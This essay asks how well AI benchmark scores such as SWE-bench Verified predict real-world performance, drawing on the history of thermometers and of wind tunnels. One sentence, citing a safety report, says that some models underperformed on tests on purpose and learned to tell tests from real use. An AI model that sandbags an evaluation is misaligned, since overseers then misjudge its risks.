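# Validity of AI Benchmarks as Measures of Real-World Performance

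## What a benchmark score is and what people infer from it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring a system's answers. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a new model. Buyers use the scores to choose products, and safety teams use them to decide whether a model needs extra precautions. Nearly all of these people want to know how the model will perform on tasks outside the benchmark. For example, an engineer who reads that a model scored 60% on a programming benchmark wants to know how well it will handle their own code. The engineer has to infer this from the score, and the inference can be wrong even if the test was run correctly.

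### From a bug report to a percentage

SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability on which most leading developers reported scores between 2024 and early 2026, shows how the parts fit together. It derives from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which was built from the public records of open-source software projects on the website GitHub. Users report bugs there as "issues". Programmers submit repairs as "pull requests", which a project's maintainers merge if they accept them. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from twelve popular projects written in Python. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests, which are short programs that run a piece of the software and check the result. Then they ran those tests before and after each repair and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing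 to passing. That left 2,294 cases, of which the best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96%.

Each such case is an item, meaning a single task or question in a benchmark. Many of the items were unfair because the issue was too vague or the tests would have rejected a correct fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original items, with three people checking each. The screening removed 68.3%, and the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified come from the remainder.

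One of the 500 items concerns SymPy, a library for doing algebra by computer. A user had reported that a function called kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and had included the few lines of code that triggered the crash. The model receives this report and a copy of SymPy from before the repair. It has to find the fault and change the code without seeing the tests. An automated grader then applies the change and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human repair and passed after it; for this item, those tests check that kernS now returns the right expression. The second group passed both before and after the repair, so a failure there means that the model has broken something else. The change must pass every test to receive any credit. The procedure does not check whether the code is readable or whether a maintainer would want it.

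The last step is aggregation. Write s_i = 1 if the answer to item i passes and s_i = 0 if it does not. The score is then

score = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_500) / 500,

so 300 solved items make 60%. Every item has the same weight in this average, whatever its difficulty or origin. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, looked at what goes into it. The screeners had judged that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need less than fifteen minutes for 39% of the items and between fifteen minutes and an hour for another 52%. Only three items would take more than four hours. Nearly half of all the items come from a single project, the web framework Django. The average also conceals which items a system solved. In one of the early experiments by Jimenez and colleagues, Claude 2 solved 110 items and a smaller model solved 91, which looks like two systems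 of roughly similar ability, but Claude 2 had solved only 42% of the items that the smaller model had.

A language model on its own only produces text. To open files, run commands and edit code, it needs a surrounding program, called a scaffold, that carries out its requests and returns the results. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the research group's own setup. The model takes one action at a time, then receives the output and a reminder of how much text it can still read and write. Epoch AI cuts off the network and deletes the part of the project's history that contains the human fix, since a model could otherwise look up the answer. It also leaves out 16 of the 500 items because they don't run reliably on its machines.

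These choices can change the score a great deal. OpenAI noted that the same GPT-4 model scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one on a smaller, easier selection of SWE-bench items. The effect is usually milder. Brand and Denain report that Claude 3.7 scored 62.3% without a custom scaffold and 70.2% with one. The public SWE-bench leaderboard has a full list that compares whole systems of any design and a separate "bash only" view for comparing language models directly. A score of "60% on SWE-bench Verified" therefore describes a model in a particular scaffold, with a particular budget, on whichever items the evaluator managed to run.

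### Three claims that people draw from 60%

Suppose a company is considering giving its bug reports to a system that scored 60%. A rival product scored 50%, and last year's version of the first system scored 40%. (These are round numbers for illustration; the best systems had passed 80% by February 2026.) The managers might draw any of three conclusions.

A *level claim* is that a system that scores 60% on the benchmark will fix about 60 of the company's next 100 bugs. A *ranking claim* is only that the system with the higher score will also do better at the company. A *trend claim* is that performance at the company improves at the same rate as the score, so if the score rose by 20 points in a year, the share of the company's bugs that the system can fix also rose by 20 points.

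People move from one of these claims to another without noticing, but one can be true when another is false. The invented figures below give the share of bugs that each system actually fixes at four companies.

| | Last year's system | Rival | This year's system | Claims that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 40% | 50% | 60% | |
| Company A | 40% | 50% | 60% | level, ranking, trend |
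| Company B | 15% | 25% | 35% | ranking, trend |
| Company C | 20% | 22% | 24% | ranking |
| Company D | 20% | 45% | 40% | trend |

If the level claim holds for every system, the other two follow, but they do not imply the level claim. Company C, for example, would use the benchmark to pick the right product, but the product would perform much worse than the company expected.

The most direct evidence for a level claim is the system's success rate on the company's own work. The company can measure this by drawing a random sample of its bugs, letting the system try to fix them, and having its engineers judge the results. The benchmark score can replace such a trial only if the items resemble the company's bugs and the grader's judgments match those of its engineers. Even an inference to other items of the same kind depends on certain conditions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking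 Epistemology*, name three that are together sufficient: the items played no part in building the model, they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Where these hold, the standard error of a 60% score on 500 items is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 56% to 64%. This range reflects only chance variation in which items were drawn, so it doesn't show how well the system would do on private code that was written under other conventions and that no model saw in training.

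Testing a ranking claim requires a benchmark score and a measured success rate at work for each of several systems, to see whether the two orderings agree. The usual summary is a rank correlation, which runs from 1 when the orderings are identical, through 0 when they are unrelated, to −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A ranking can stay the same even when the scores change. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that when researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark, with newly collected pictures, the models did about 11% to 14% worse than on the original but kept the same ranking. This result can't be assumed to hold for other benchmarks. If one developer's model has seen the answers in training and another's has not, their ranking is in doubt as well as their scores.

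To support a trend claim, someone has to measure both the score and the real work repeatedly, using the same procedure each time. In February 2026, Epoch AI improved its scaffold and raised its limits, and scores rose significantly. Comparing the old scores with the new ones would have overstated how much the models had improved, so Epoch AI reran key models. In the same month, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after an audit. It rejected a trend claim in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), arguing that further gains no longer reflected real improvement in software development.

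All three claims are about what the system can do. Whether using it would make the company better off is a further, causal question. The standard way to answer it is a randomized trial, which decides by chance which people or tasks get the system, so that a systematic difference in results comes from the system and not from who chose to use it.

### A scale that always reads 3 kg too high

Imagine a bathroom scale with a fault: it always adds 3 kg. A person who weighs 70 kg steps on it five times and reads 73 kg five times. The scale has excellent reliability, which is how far repeated measurements of the same thing agree. It is also wrong, and no amount of repetition will reveal the fault. If w is the true weight, the nth reading is

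reading_n = w + b + e_n,

where b is the constant error (here 3 kg) and e_n is a random wobble that differs from one reading to the next. If the wobble averages zero, taking many readings shrinks its effect and leaves b untouched. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on the use of language models as graders, draws the same line: random error is a matter of reliability, systematic error a matter of validity.

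Validity is how well evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. For example, a scale that is always off by the same amount can give the wrong answer to someone who wants to know whether they weigh less than 72 kg. But the same readings will correctly show which of two people is heavier, or how much weight a dieter has lost since March. So it makes little sense to call a scale or a benchmark valid without saying for what use. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M supports the inference I only together with some assumptions A. Validation consists of finding evidence for A.

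With most benchmarks, comparing scores is less reliable than comparing weights from a scale that is off by the same amount for everyone, because a benchmark's error can differ between systems. A benchmark may overstate one system's performance by twenty points and another's by two.

A better scale could measure weight correctly, but many tests aim at a *construct*, an ability or property that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or reasoning. Unlike the scale with the 3 kg error, such a test can go wrong by measuring something else very accurately. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written by Keller, Steed and Bergman for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes a common case in which people claim that a system is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured its accuracy at answering maths problems. *Construct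 validity* is how well a test measures the construct it names, so here it depends on how closely that accuracy tracks mathematical reasoning.

A *criterion*, by contrast, is an outcome outside the test that the score should predict and that people can usually observe directly. For SWE-bench Verified, the natural construct is something like skill in software engineering, and a natural criterion is whether maintainers accept the code. *Predictive validity* is how well scores predict the criterion. A test can have predictive validity even if no one knows what it measures, and that may be enough for an employer who only wants to hire well.

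### Where the concern comes from

This vocabulary comes from psychology. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to decide what publishers should investigate before selling a psychological test. It settled on four kinds of validity. One of them, construct validity, was new, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained it at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. In the older procedure they describe, the investigator gives people the test, obtains an independent measure of the criterion for the same people, and computes the correlation. This works for a test that should predict job performance, but not for a test of a trait like anxiety, because no single outcome could serve as the standard. The investigator instead has to check whether the scores behave as a theory of the trait predicts.

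Machine learning researchers took up these ideas late. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argued that computer scientists tended to treat a construct and their measure of it as the same thing. One of their examples is software that US health care programmes used to pick patients for extra help. Its designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but had it predict which patients would have the greatest costs. Costs depend on access to care as well as illness, and Black patients had very different past costs from white patients with comparable needs. In one such model, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. Such a system can predict costs well and pass the usual checks in computer science, but still choose the wrong people.

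*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) does not deny that benchmarks are useful, but argues that no finite collection of convenient tasks can support claims of generality. Modern benchmarks date from the 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA wanted to measure progress in the speech recognition and translation projects it funded. The tests used narrow, practical tasks close to the work the systems were meant to do. Later, people came to treat benchmarks such as ImageNet for pictures and GLUE for English text as measures of "visual understanding" or "language understanding" in general. Raji and colleagues compare these benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to show everything in the whole wide world.

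The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. Bengio, Clare and colleagues think tests often overstate usefulness, and they cite a study in which an AI agent's code worked but needed considerable human effort before anyone could use it in a real project. Tests may well understate risk. In experiments, some models have done worse on tests than they could, and models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed. The report also relies on a trend claim, since it plots scores on SWE-bench Verified and three other benchmarks from 2023 to 2025 to show how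 AI has improved.

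## How thermometers came to be trusted without a standard to check them against

Anyone with an object of known weight can check whether a bathroom scale is accurate. The people who built the first thermometers could not check them against the true temperature, because they could learn it only from a thermometer. Evaluators of AI systems have a similar problem when they measure reasoning, since nobody can look up how well a model reasons and compare that with its score.

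In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang explains how scientists arrived at thermometers that deserve trust. The book takes up the subject of a 2001 paper on the search for the "real" scale of temperature. A set of NYU lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduces many of the historical measurements Chang discusses.

### Why the problem is circular

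A simple thermometer is a glass bulb of liquid with a narrow tube on top. The maker marks the height of the liquid in melting ice as 0 and its height in boiling water as 100, then divides the length between the marks into 100 equal parts. This gives correct temperatures only if the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree. Different liquids can't all do that, because thermometers made in this way disagree between the two marks:

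| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

If there is a true temperature, at most one of these columns can be right throughout. Finding out which by heating each liquid degree by degree and checking whether it expands evenly would require a thermometer already known to be right.

Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws). We want to know a quantity X, here temperature, but can observe only another quantity Y, here the height of a liquid, so we need a law X = f(Y) to infer X from Y. To test the law, we would need pairs of values of X and Y, but we can get the values of X only from the law itself.

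Physical theory can't easily settle how to measure temperature. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a theory about temperature doesn't apply in a definite way to particular objects until someone has chosen a way to measure temperature. Using the theory to make that choice would be circular too.

### From sensation to fixed points

People could tell hot from cold before they had instruments. Sensation ranks things roughly by temperature, but it can be inconsistent. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both into lukewarm water, it will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second.

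A thermoscope, which is a thermometer without a numbered scale, gives the same reading wherever you place it in the lukewarm water. It also corrects less obvious mistakes of sensation. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, mentions that caves are warmer in summer than in winter, contrary to how they feel. People first trusted thermoscopes because the fluid rose when things felt hotter, but Chang argues that a new standard has to agree with the old one only in most cases, so a thermoscope can still correct sensation. Its readings are consistent where sensations conflict, which is a reason to prefer it.

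A thermoscope can only show that one thing is hotter than another, or that two things are equally hot. Giving it a numerical scale requires fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. The astronomer Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman marked thermometers by his own standard. Proposed fixed points included melting butter, the heat of blood, the temperature of the Paris Observatory's cellars and the hottest water a person could bear to keep a hand in. The boiling point of water turned out not to be fixed either, though it had looked much better than most of these.

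*How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) reports that even the best thermometers of the time differed by several degrees Fahrenheit in where they marked the boiling point of water. In 1776 the Royal Society of London appointed a committee to deal with the problem. One known cause was that water boils at a lower temperature when the air pressure is lower, which the committee could address by setting a standard pressure. It was harder to deal with the fact that water in the same room could boil at different temperatures. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, had found that water went on warming by more than a degree between the first bubbles and a violent boil.

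De Luc suspected that air dissolved in the water was producing bubbles too early. He shook a flask of water almost constantly for four weeks to get the air out. The water then reached 112.2 °C before boiling explosively. Later experimenters found that the container also mattered. In 1812 the chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that water boiled at 101.232 °C in a glass vessel and at 100.000 °C in a metal one, and that adding iron filings to the glass vessel lowered the temperature to 100.000 °C. By 1869 Georg Krebs had heated liquid water to 200 °C.

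The boiling point survived as a standard because people learned how to keep it steady. Henry Cavendish recommended keeping the thermometer in the steam, out of the water, in a closed vessel. De Luc objected that steam and water are so mixed up during boiling that one could hardly be steadier than the other. But in 1842 François Marcet found that when water boiled at over 105 °C, the steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100 °C. The steam point also depended on dust. Around 1880 John Aitken showed that dust-free steam can cool below the usual temperature without condensing. Earlier experimenters had avoided this problem by luck, because ordinary air is dusty and none of them had thought to filter it.

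Water boils at 100 °C under conditions that took a century of work to identify. In Chang's view, scientists manufactured the fixed points, meaning they learned which vessels, pressures and procedures would give a steady result. They could do this before they agreed on why water boils, using instruments that showed only whether a reading had changed.

### De Luc's mixing test

Two fixed points still left open what happens between them. De Luc tried to settle this in 1772 by making water of a known temperature. If m₁ grams of water at temperature T₁ are mixed with m₂ grams at T₂, and no heat escapes, the mixture should have the temperature

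T = (m₁T₁ + m₂T₂) / (m₁ + m₂).

Mixing equal amounts of water at 0 °C and 100 °C should therefore give 50 °C, and mixing one part at 100 °C with three parts at 0 °C should give 25 °C. A good thermometer would show these temperatures.

De Luc used a scale on which water boils at 80 degrees, so the midpoint was 40. His results for different fillings, with Celsius equivalents, were as follows.

| Filling | Reading (80-degree scale) | Reading (°C) |
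|---|---|---|
| *Calculated temperature* | *40.0* | *50.0* |
| Mercury | 38.6 | 48.3 |
| Olive oil | 37.8 | 47.3 |
| Camomile oil | 37.2 | 46.5 |
| Thyme oil | 37.0 | 46.3 |
| Saturated salt water | 34.9 | 43.6 |
| Alcohol | 33.7 | 42.1 |
| Water | 19.2 | 24.0 |

Mercury came closest to matching the calculated temperatures, and De Luc concluded that nature had given us this mineral for making thermometers. Even mercury did not expand quite evenly by this test, moving 5.3 degrees near the boiling point and 4.6 near the freezing point for every 5 degrees of calculated temperature.

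The formula assumes that the amount of heat needed to warm a gram of water by one degree, c, is the same whether the water is cold or hot, which De Luc could not check. In the mixture of equal parts, each gram of hot water gives up c(100 − T) and each gram of cold water takes in cT. If c is constant, the two are equal when T = 50. If c instead fell steadily by 13% between freezing and boiling, the mixture would be at about 48.3 °C, which is what the mercury thermometer showed, so its reading would be correct at this point. If c rose steadily by 13%, the mixture would be at about 51.5 °C and the reading would be more than 3 degrees too low.

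Finding out how c varies with temperature would require measuring how much heat it takes to warm water from 10 to 11 °C, from 80 to 81 °C and so on. Those measurements again require a thermometer known to be accurate.

De Luc's critics had theoretical reasons to doubt that c was constant, but they disagreed about the direction of the error. Most of them believed that heat was a substance, caloric, which flowed into bodies and warmed them. John Dalton noted in 1808 that hot and cold water shrink slightly when mixed. He thought this reduced the water's capacity to hold caloric, so the mixture had to be hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy had used another version of the caloric theory in 1803 to argue that it had to be colder. Both could explain the same thermometer readings, and they had no independent measurement of the temperature to settle the disagreement.

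Caloric theory also gave people a reason to prefer gases in thermometers. Experiments in 1802 had shown that all gases expand by the same fraction when warmed by the same amount, and theorists supposed that the forces between gas particles were too weak to disturb the effect of heat. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace derived from assumptions about caloric that the volume of a gas at constant pressure is proportional to its temperature. His conclusion was close to what physicists believe today, but his argument relied on caloric, which doesn't exist. Chang also points out a gap in the simpler argument about weak forces. Even if only temperature affects the volume of a gas, the volume need not rise in a straight line with temperature.

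### Regnault's comparability test

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault stopped trying to show that a thermometer was right and instead tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, a property he called comparability. Any type that gives true temperatures must at least have this property. An experimenter can test for it without knowing the true temperature, by building several thermometers of one type that differ in some way that should not matter and checking whether they agree in the same bath.

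Regnault built mercury thermometers from different kinds of glass. All of them read 100 in steam, but their readings diverged at higher temperatures. The table, calculated from Chang's figures as given in NYU's notes, shows how many degrees each one read above or below an air thermometer.

| Air thermometer | Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Ordinary glass | Green glass | Swedish glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
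| 150 | +0.40 | −0.20 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| 200 | +1.25 | −0.30 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| 250 | +3.00 | +0.05 | +1.85 | +1.44 |
| 300 | +5.72 | +1.08 | – | – |
| 350 | +10.50 | +4.00 | – | – |

In the last row, two mercury thermometers in the same conditions differ by 6.5 degrees because glass also expands when heated. The bulb grows along with the mercury, and the column shows only the difference between the two. Mercury expands about seven times as much as ordinary glass, so the kind of glass noticeably affects the reading. Air expands more than a hundred times as much as glass, so the container matters far less.

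Regnault varied the density of the air in his air thermometers. One held air at a pressure of about 763 mm of mercury at the freezing point, and another at about 583 mm. At the highest temperature in the series, they read 339.68 and 339.39 degrees, a difference of 0.29. Below 250 degrees, they never differed by more than 0.17. Regnault concluded that the air thermometer was the only one to rely on above 100 °C.

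Air passed Regnault's test and liquid failed it, but writing about AI has slightly distorted this history. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites Chang's 2001 paper for the claim that disagreements between thermometers revealed the importance of a "reliable liquid indicator".

The test rests on one assumption, that a real physical property can't have two values in the same situation. Chang calls this the principle of single value. No experiment could establish it, since anyone who found two values would conclude that an instrument was faulty or that the property was not real. But it is a much weaker assumption than De Luc's, because it involves no theory of heat.

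Regnault even used a mercury thermometer as part of the air thermometer, to find the temperature of the air in its connecting tubes. Although mercury thermometers had just been discredited, this did little harm, because the tubes held so little air and mercury was accurate enough at the moderate temperatures there. In any case, the test was whether the final readings agreed, and they did.

The method might not have singled out one type of thermometer. Every type might have failed, or several might have passed while disagreeing with each other. There are signs of such disagreement among gases. At about 320 °C, a thermometer filled with sulphuric acid gas read almost 3 degrees lower than an air thermometer. Regnault could also have kept varying other features of the air thermometer indefinitely. Granados Mateo emphasises that someone had to judge when the agreement was good enough to go on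 with other work.

### Thomson's absolute temperature

Regnault's choice of air still made temperature depend on the behaviour of one substance. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition independent of any particular substance and looked for one in the theory of heat engines. A heat engine takes in heat at a high temperature, turns some of it into work and gives off the rest at a lower temperature. Sadi Carnot had shown in 1824 that the efficiency of an ideal engine, one without friction or any other waste, depends only on the two temperatures, whether it runs on steam, air or anything else.

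Thomson's first definition, from 1848, made every degree worth the same amount of work. A unit of heat that passed through an ideal engine and came out one degree cooler would always yield the same work, at any point on the scale. As Saslow (2020), in *A History of Thermodynamics*, notes, the theory behind this definition treated heat as something that is conserved, like the water that passes through a mill. James Joule then convinced Thomson that an engine uses up some of the heat to produce the work. Thomson's second definition, published in 1854, takes this into account:

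T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂,

where Q₁ is the heat that an ideal engine takes in at temperature T₁ and Q₂ is the heat that it gives off at T₂.

For example, an ideal engine running between boiling and freezing water would give off about 73.2 units of heat for every 100 it took in. The absolute temperature of boiling water is therefore 100/73.2, or about 1.366, times that of freezing water. If we also set the difference between them at 100 degrees, freezing water must be at 100/0.366, or about 273 degrees, and boiling water at 373.

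The two definitions give different scales, even though both come from the theory of heat engines and neither refers to a particular substance. If both scales are set to 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling, a body at 200 degrees on the air thermometer is at about 180 on Thomson's first scale and almost exactly 200 on the second.

Nobody can build an ideal engine, so the definition could not be used in a laboratory until someone connected it to a real instrument. Thomson showed that a gas thermometer would give absolute temperature exactly if the gas were ideal, which means roughly that its particles do not attract or repel each other. An ideal gas stays at the same temperature when it flows through a narrow opening into a region of lower pressure. Joule and Thomson measured how much real gases cooled when they flowed through such an opening, and used the results to calculate how far off a real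 gas thermometer should be. The corrections were small. According to NYU's notes, an air thermometer reads 199.82 at 200 on the absolute scale (shifted to start at freezing) and 299.59 at 300.

Weidinger and colleagues associate the Kelvin scale with quantum mechanics, but Thomson's definitions are about half a century older than quantum mechanics. The kelvin no longer depends on water or any other particular material. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is now one of several units that scientists define by fixing the value of a constant of nature. The kelvin is defined by the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to energy and is fixed at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A laboratory measuring temperature in kelvins still has to build an instrument and work out its errors.

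### How a rough standard can improve itself

Joule and Thomson had to measure the cooling of the gas with ordinary thermometers, the instruments they wanted to correct. Chang calls this kind of procedure *epistemic iteration*. People adopt an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. They relied on sensation to develop thermoscopes, then used thermoscopes to correct sensation. Thermoscopes also let them find fixed points, which they used to make thermometers with numbers. With those thermometers, they found that the fixed points varied more than they had thought.

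The correction of the air thermometer shows why this need not be a vicious circle. In a version of the calculation from 1887, associated with Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier, a real gas follows the law

pv = (1 − φ)RT,

where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant and φ is a small number that would be zero for an ideal gas. The Joule–Thomson measurements give φ = 0.001173 (p/p₀)(T₀/T)³, with p₀ for standard pressure and T₀ for the absolute temperature of melting ice. To correct a reading one needs φ, and to calculate φ one needs the correct temperature T. The way in is to put the uncorrected reading in place of T, work out φ, correct the reading, and repeat.

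Suppose the first reading, at around 300 °C, is wrong by 0.4 degrees. At standard pressure φ is then about 0.00013, and the mistake changes it by about 0.2%. This shifts the corrected temperature by less than a thousandth of a degree, so after one round the first thermometer's error hardly matters. If φ had been large or had changed steeply with temperature, each round might have increased the error. Chang points out that scientists have to show that the corrections shrink for every gas, and that Joule and Thomson stopped after one round without showing this.

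Iteration also allowed scientists to extend the scale to temperatures where the old instruments stopped working. A mercury thermometer can't measure temperatures at which mercury is solid. When Cavendish set out to measure mercury's freezing point, he had to assume that mercury keeps contracting regularly until it freezes. Claude Pouillet later measured the freezing point with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which measures temperature electrically. These very different instruments all gave results of around −40 °C.

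### Does agreement show that the instruments are right?

Five copies of a bathroom scale that reads 3 kg too high would agree with one another and pass Regnault's test, but they would all be wrong. The same could in principle be true of air thermometers, and some philosophers have concluded that measurement can't tell us about a temperature that exists independently of our instruments. The physicist Ernst Mach argued in 1896 that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people choose one fluid as the standard, because only that choice gives "equal steps of temperature" a meaning. Chang does not think the choice was arbitrary, but holds that we can't compare our measurements with reality itself. Chang therefore takes progress in thermometry to mean that the system of instruments and theories becomes more coherent, precise and useful, rather than closer to the truth in the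 sense of matching reality itself.

Isaac accepts this history and defends a limited realism. The argument starts from the fact that scientists often measure one quantity by methods that rely on different theories. In the early twentieth century, for example, Jean Perrin worked out the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance (Avogadro's constant) from the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan obtained a similar number from the electric charge on drops of oil. The jittering that Perrin used as evidence was only a nuisance in Millikan's experiment. Five copies of a flawed scale would all make the same error, but a flaw in one of these methods would not be expected to produce the same error in the other.

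Isaac also argues from precision. Scientists can make a classification fit by redrawing its categories, as they did when they redefined "planet", but they can't decide that 101.2 and 100.0 are the same number. If repeated measurements keep getting closer together, something in the world must be stable enough to allow it. Isaac concludes that successful measurement reveals real fixed points and the relative distances between them, even if our theory of what temperature is turns out to be wrong.

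This is a good reply where the methods are independent, but Regnault's air thermometers were not. They held air at different densities but shared the same gas and design, so their agreement could rule out only some faults. The link to heat engines is stronger evidence because it brought in measurements of a different kind. Even so, Thomson chose his second definition of temperature partly because it was likely to match the air thermometer closely. The spacing between temperatures also seems to depend more on our choices than the fixed points do, since Thomson's two definitions space the same states of matter differently. Water almost certainly boils at a stable temperature under the right conditions, but whether boiling water is as far in temperature from freezing water as from a body at 200 °C depends on the definition of temperature as well as on nature.

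### What carries over to AI benchmarks

Regnault's method is the easiest part to apply to benchmarks, because it does not require knowing a model's true ability. An evaluator can change something that should not affect the ability being tested, such as the wording of the items, and see whether the scores stay the same. If they change by more than chance would explain, the benchmark is also measuring something else. Stable scores do not show that the benchmark measures the right thing. The history of the boiling point also gives evaluators a good reason to record test conditions. The same water boiled at different temperatures in glass and in metal, much as a model's score on SWE-bench Verified depends partly on its scaffold.

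Thermometers filled with different liquids can put temperatures in the same order but give very different measurements of how fast something is warming. While a mercury thermometer rises from 0 to 25 degrees, a water thermometer rises by 5, and while mercury rises from 75 to 100, water rises by 43. Benchmark percentages may have the same problem. A rise from 20% to 40% need not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 60% to 80%, so a benchmark could support ranking claims and still mislead people about the pace of progress.

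Some psychologists take encouragement from thermometry, reasoning that temperature also began as a vague matter of more and less. In *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, Larroulet Philippi discusses the psychologist Joel Michell's warning that success with temperature does not show that every attribute that comes in degrees is a quantity. Larroulet Philippi does not think Michell's arguments rule out measuring mental attributes, but holds that the optimists still have a lot to prove.

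A theory eventually connected thermometer readings to heat, work and pressure, so scientists could calculate a thermometer's error from other measurements. No theory does this for reasoning in AI systems, and researchers disagree about whether reasoning is a single ability. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one general factor behind the scores on several benchmarks but cites earlier work that found three, including reasoning. The answer affects whether Regnault's test can be used across different benchmarks. If two thermometers give different readings for the same cup of water, at least one is wrong, but if two reasoning benchmarks rank models differently, one may be faulty or they may be measuring different abilities correctly. Matching rankings are ambiguous too, because developers can train a model to do well on both benchmarks.

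## How aerospace ties models and tests to flight

Aircraft engineers have an advantage over anyone who tries to measure reasoning. They know enough about airflow to work out when a test on a small model should match the real aircraft, and they can later fly the aircraft to check. They have still made fatal mistakes, in one case after tests much harder than the rules required.

### Why a small model in ordinary air misleads

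In a wind tunnel, a fan drives air past a model while a balance measures the forces on it. Engineers carry the result over to the aircraft with the formula

F = C ρ V² L²,

where F is a force such as lift, ρ is the density of the air, V is its speed and L is a length that represents the size of the aircraft, such as the distance from the front edge of the wing to the back. The coefficient C depends on the aircraft's shape and its angle to the air. Engineers measure F on the model, work out C, and then use the same C with the size and speed of the real aircraft.

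The difficulty is that C can also depend on the Reynolds number,

Re = ρVL / μ,

where μ is the viscosity of the air, or its internal friction. The Reynolds number compares the effect of the air's momentum with the effect of this friction. Margoulis (1921), in *A New Method of Testing Models in Wind Tunnels*, listed equal Reynolds numbers as one of two essential conditions for applying model results at full scale.

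A wing that measures 2 m from front to back and flies at 50 m/s near the ground, where ρ is about 1.2 kg/m³ and μ is about 0.000018 kg/(m·s), has an Re of about 6.7 million. On a 1/20-scale model, the wing measures 10 cm, and its Re in the same air at the same speed is only about 330,000. Friction therefore matters twenty times as much relative to momentum, and the air may break away from the model's wing at a point where it would still follow the real one. Matching the real wing's Re by raising the speed alone would take a wind of 1,000 m/s, about three times the speed of sound, where air flows quite differently.

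Max Munk, a German engineer at the US National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the forerunner of NASA, proposed a better way in *On a new type of wind tunnel* (1921). Compressing air raises its density but not its viscosity. At 20 atmospheres the density is about 24 kg/m³, so the model's Reynolds number is

24 × 50 × 0.1 / 0.000018 ≈ 6.7 million,

the same as the aircraft's. The force on the model is then 20 × 1/400, or one-twentieth, of the force on the aircraft, and C is the same for both. The model is still tiny and the air is far denser than any an aircraft flies through, but the two differences cancel. Engineers call this similarity: test and use may differ in many ways as long as they match in the quantities that determine the result.

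NACA completed its Variable Density Tunnel in March 1923. *The N.A.C.A. Variable-Density Wind Tunnel*, by Jacobs and Abbott, describes the tunnel after a fire and two rebuilds. It sat inside a riveted steel tank, and compressors took about 70 minutes to fill the tank to 20 atmospheres. The staff worked the balance from outside and watched the model through small windows.

Matching the Reynolds number did not remove other known differences between the tunnel and the open sky, so the staff corrected for them separately. The struts that held the model also caught the wind, so the staff measured the force on the struts alone by putting a hollow dummy wing around them, mounted separately from the balance. They tested wings upright and upside down to check whether the air flowed at a slight angle. They also calculated how the tunnel walls affected the flow.

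### Checking the tunnel against flight

Laster, Stanewsky and colleagues explain in *Reynolds Number Scaling at Transonic Speeds* that most wind tunnels used in aircraft development could not reach the Reynolds numbers of full-scale flight, so engineers had to extrapolate to flight conditions for decades. The tunnel results for the C-141, a large American military jet transport, turned out to be seriously wrong.

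When an aircraft flies close to the speed of sound, the air over the top of the wing speeds up past the speed of sound, then slows abruptly at a shock wave. Cahill and Connor (1979), in *Correlation of Data Related to Shock-Induced Trailing-Edge Separation*, report that the shock on the C-141's wing was sometimes farther back in flight than in the wind tunnel, by as much as 20% of the distance from the wing's front edge to its back edge. This changed the lift and the wing's tendency to tip the nose up or down. The potential for error was greatest in the conditions that determine how strong a wing has to be.

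In the tunnel, the layer of slow air next to the wing's surface separated near the back edge, behind the shock. This changed the pressure there and moved the shock forward. Engineers confirmed the link by fitting a model with small vanes that kept the air attached. The shock moved even though the vanes were behind it.

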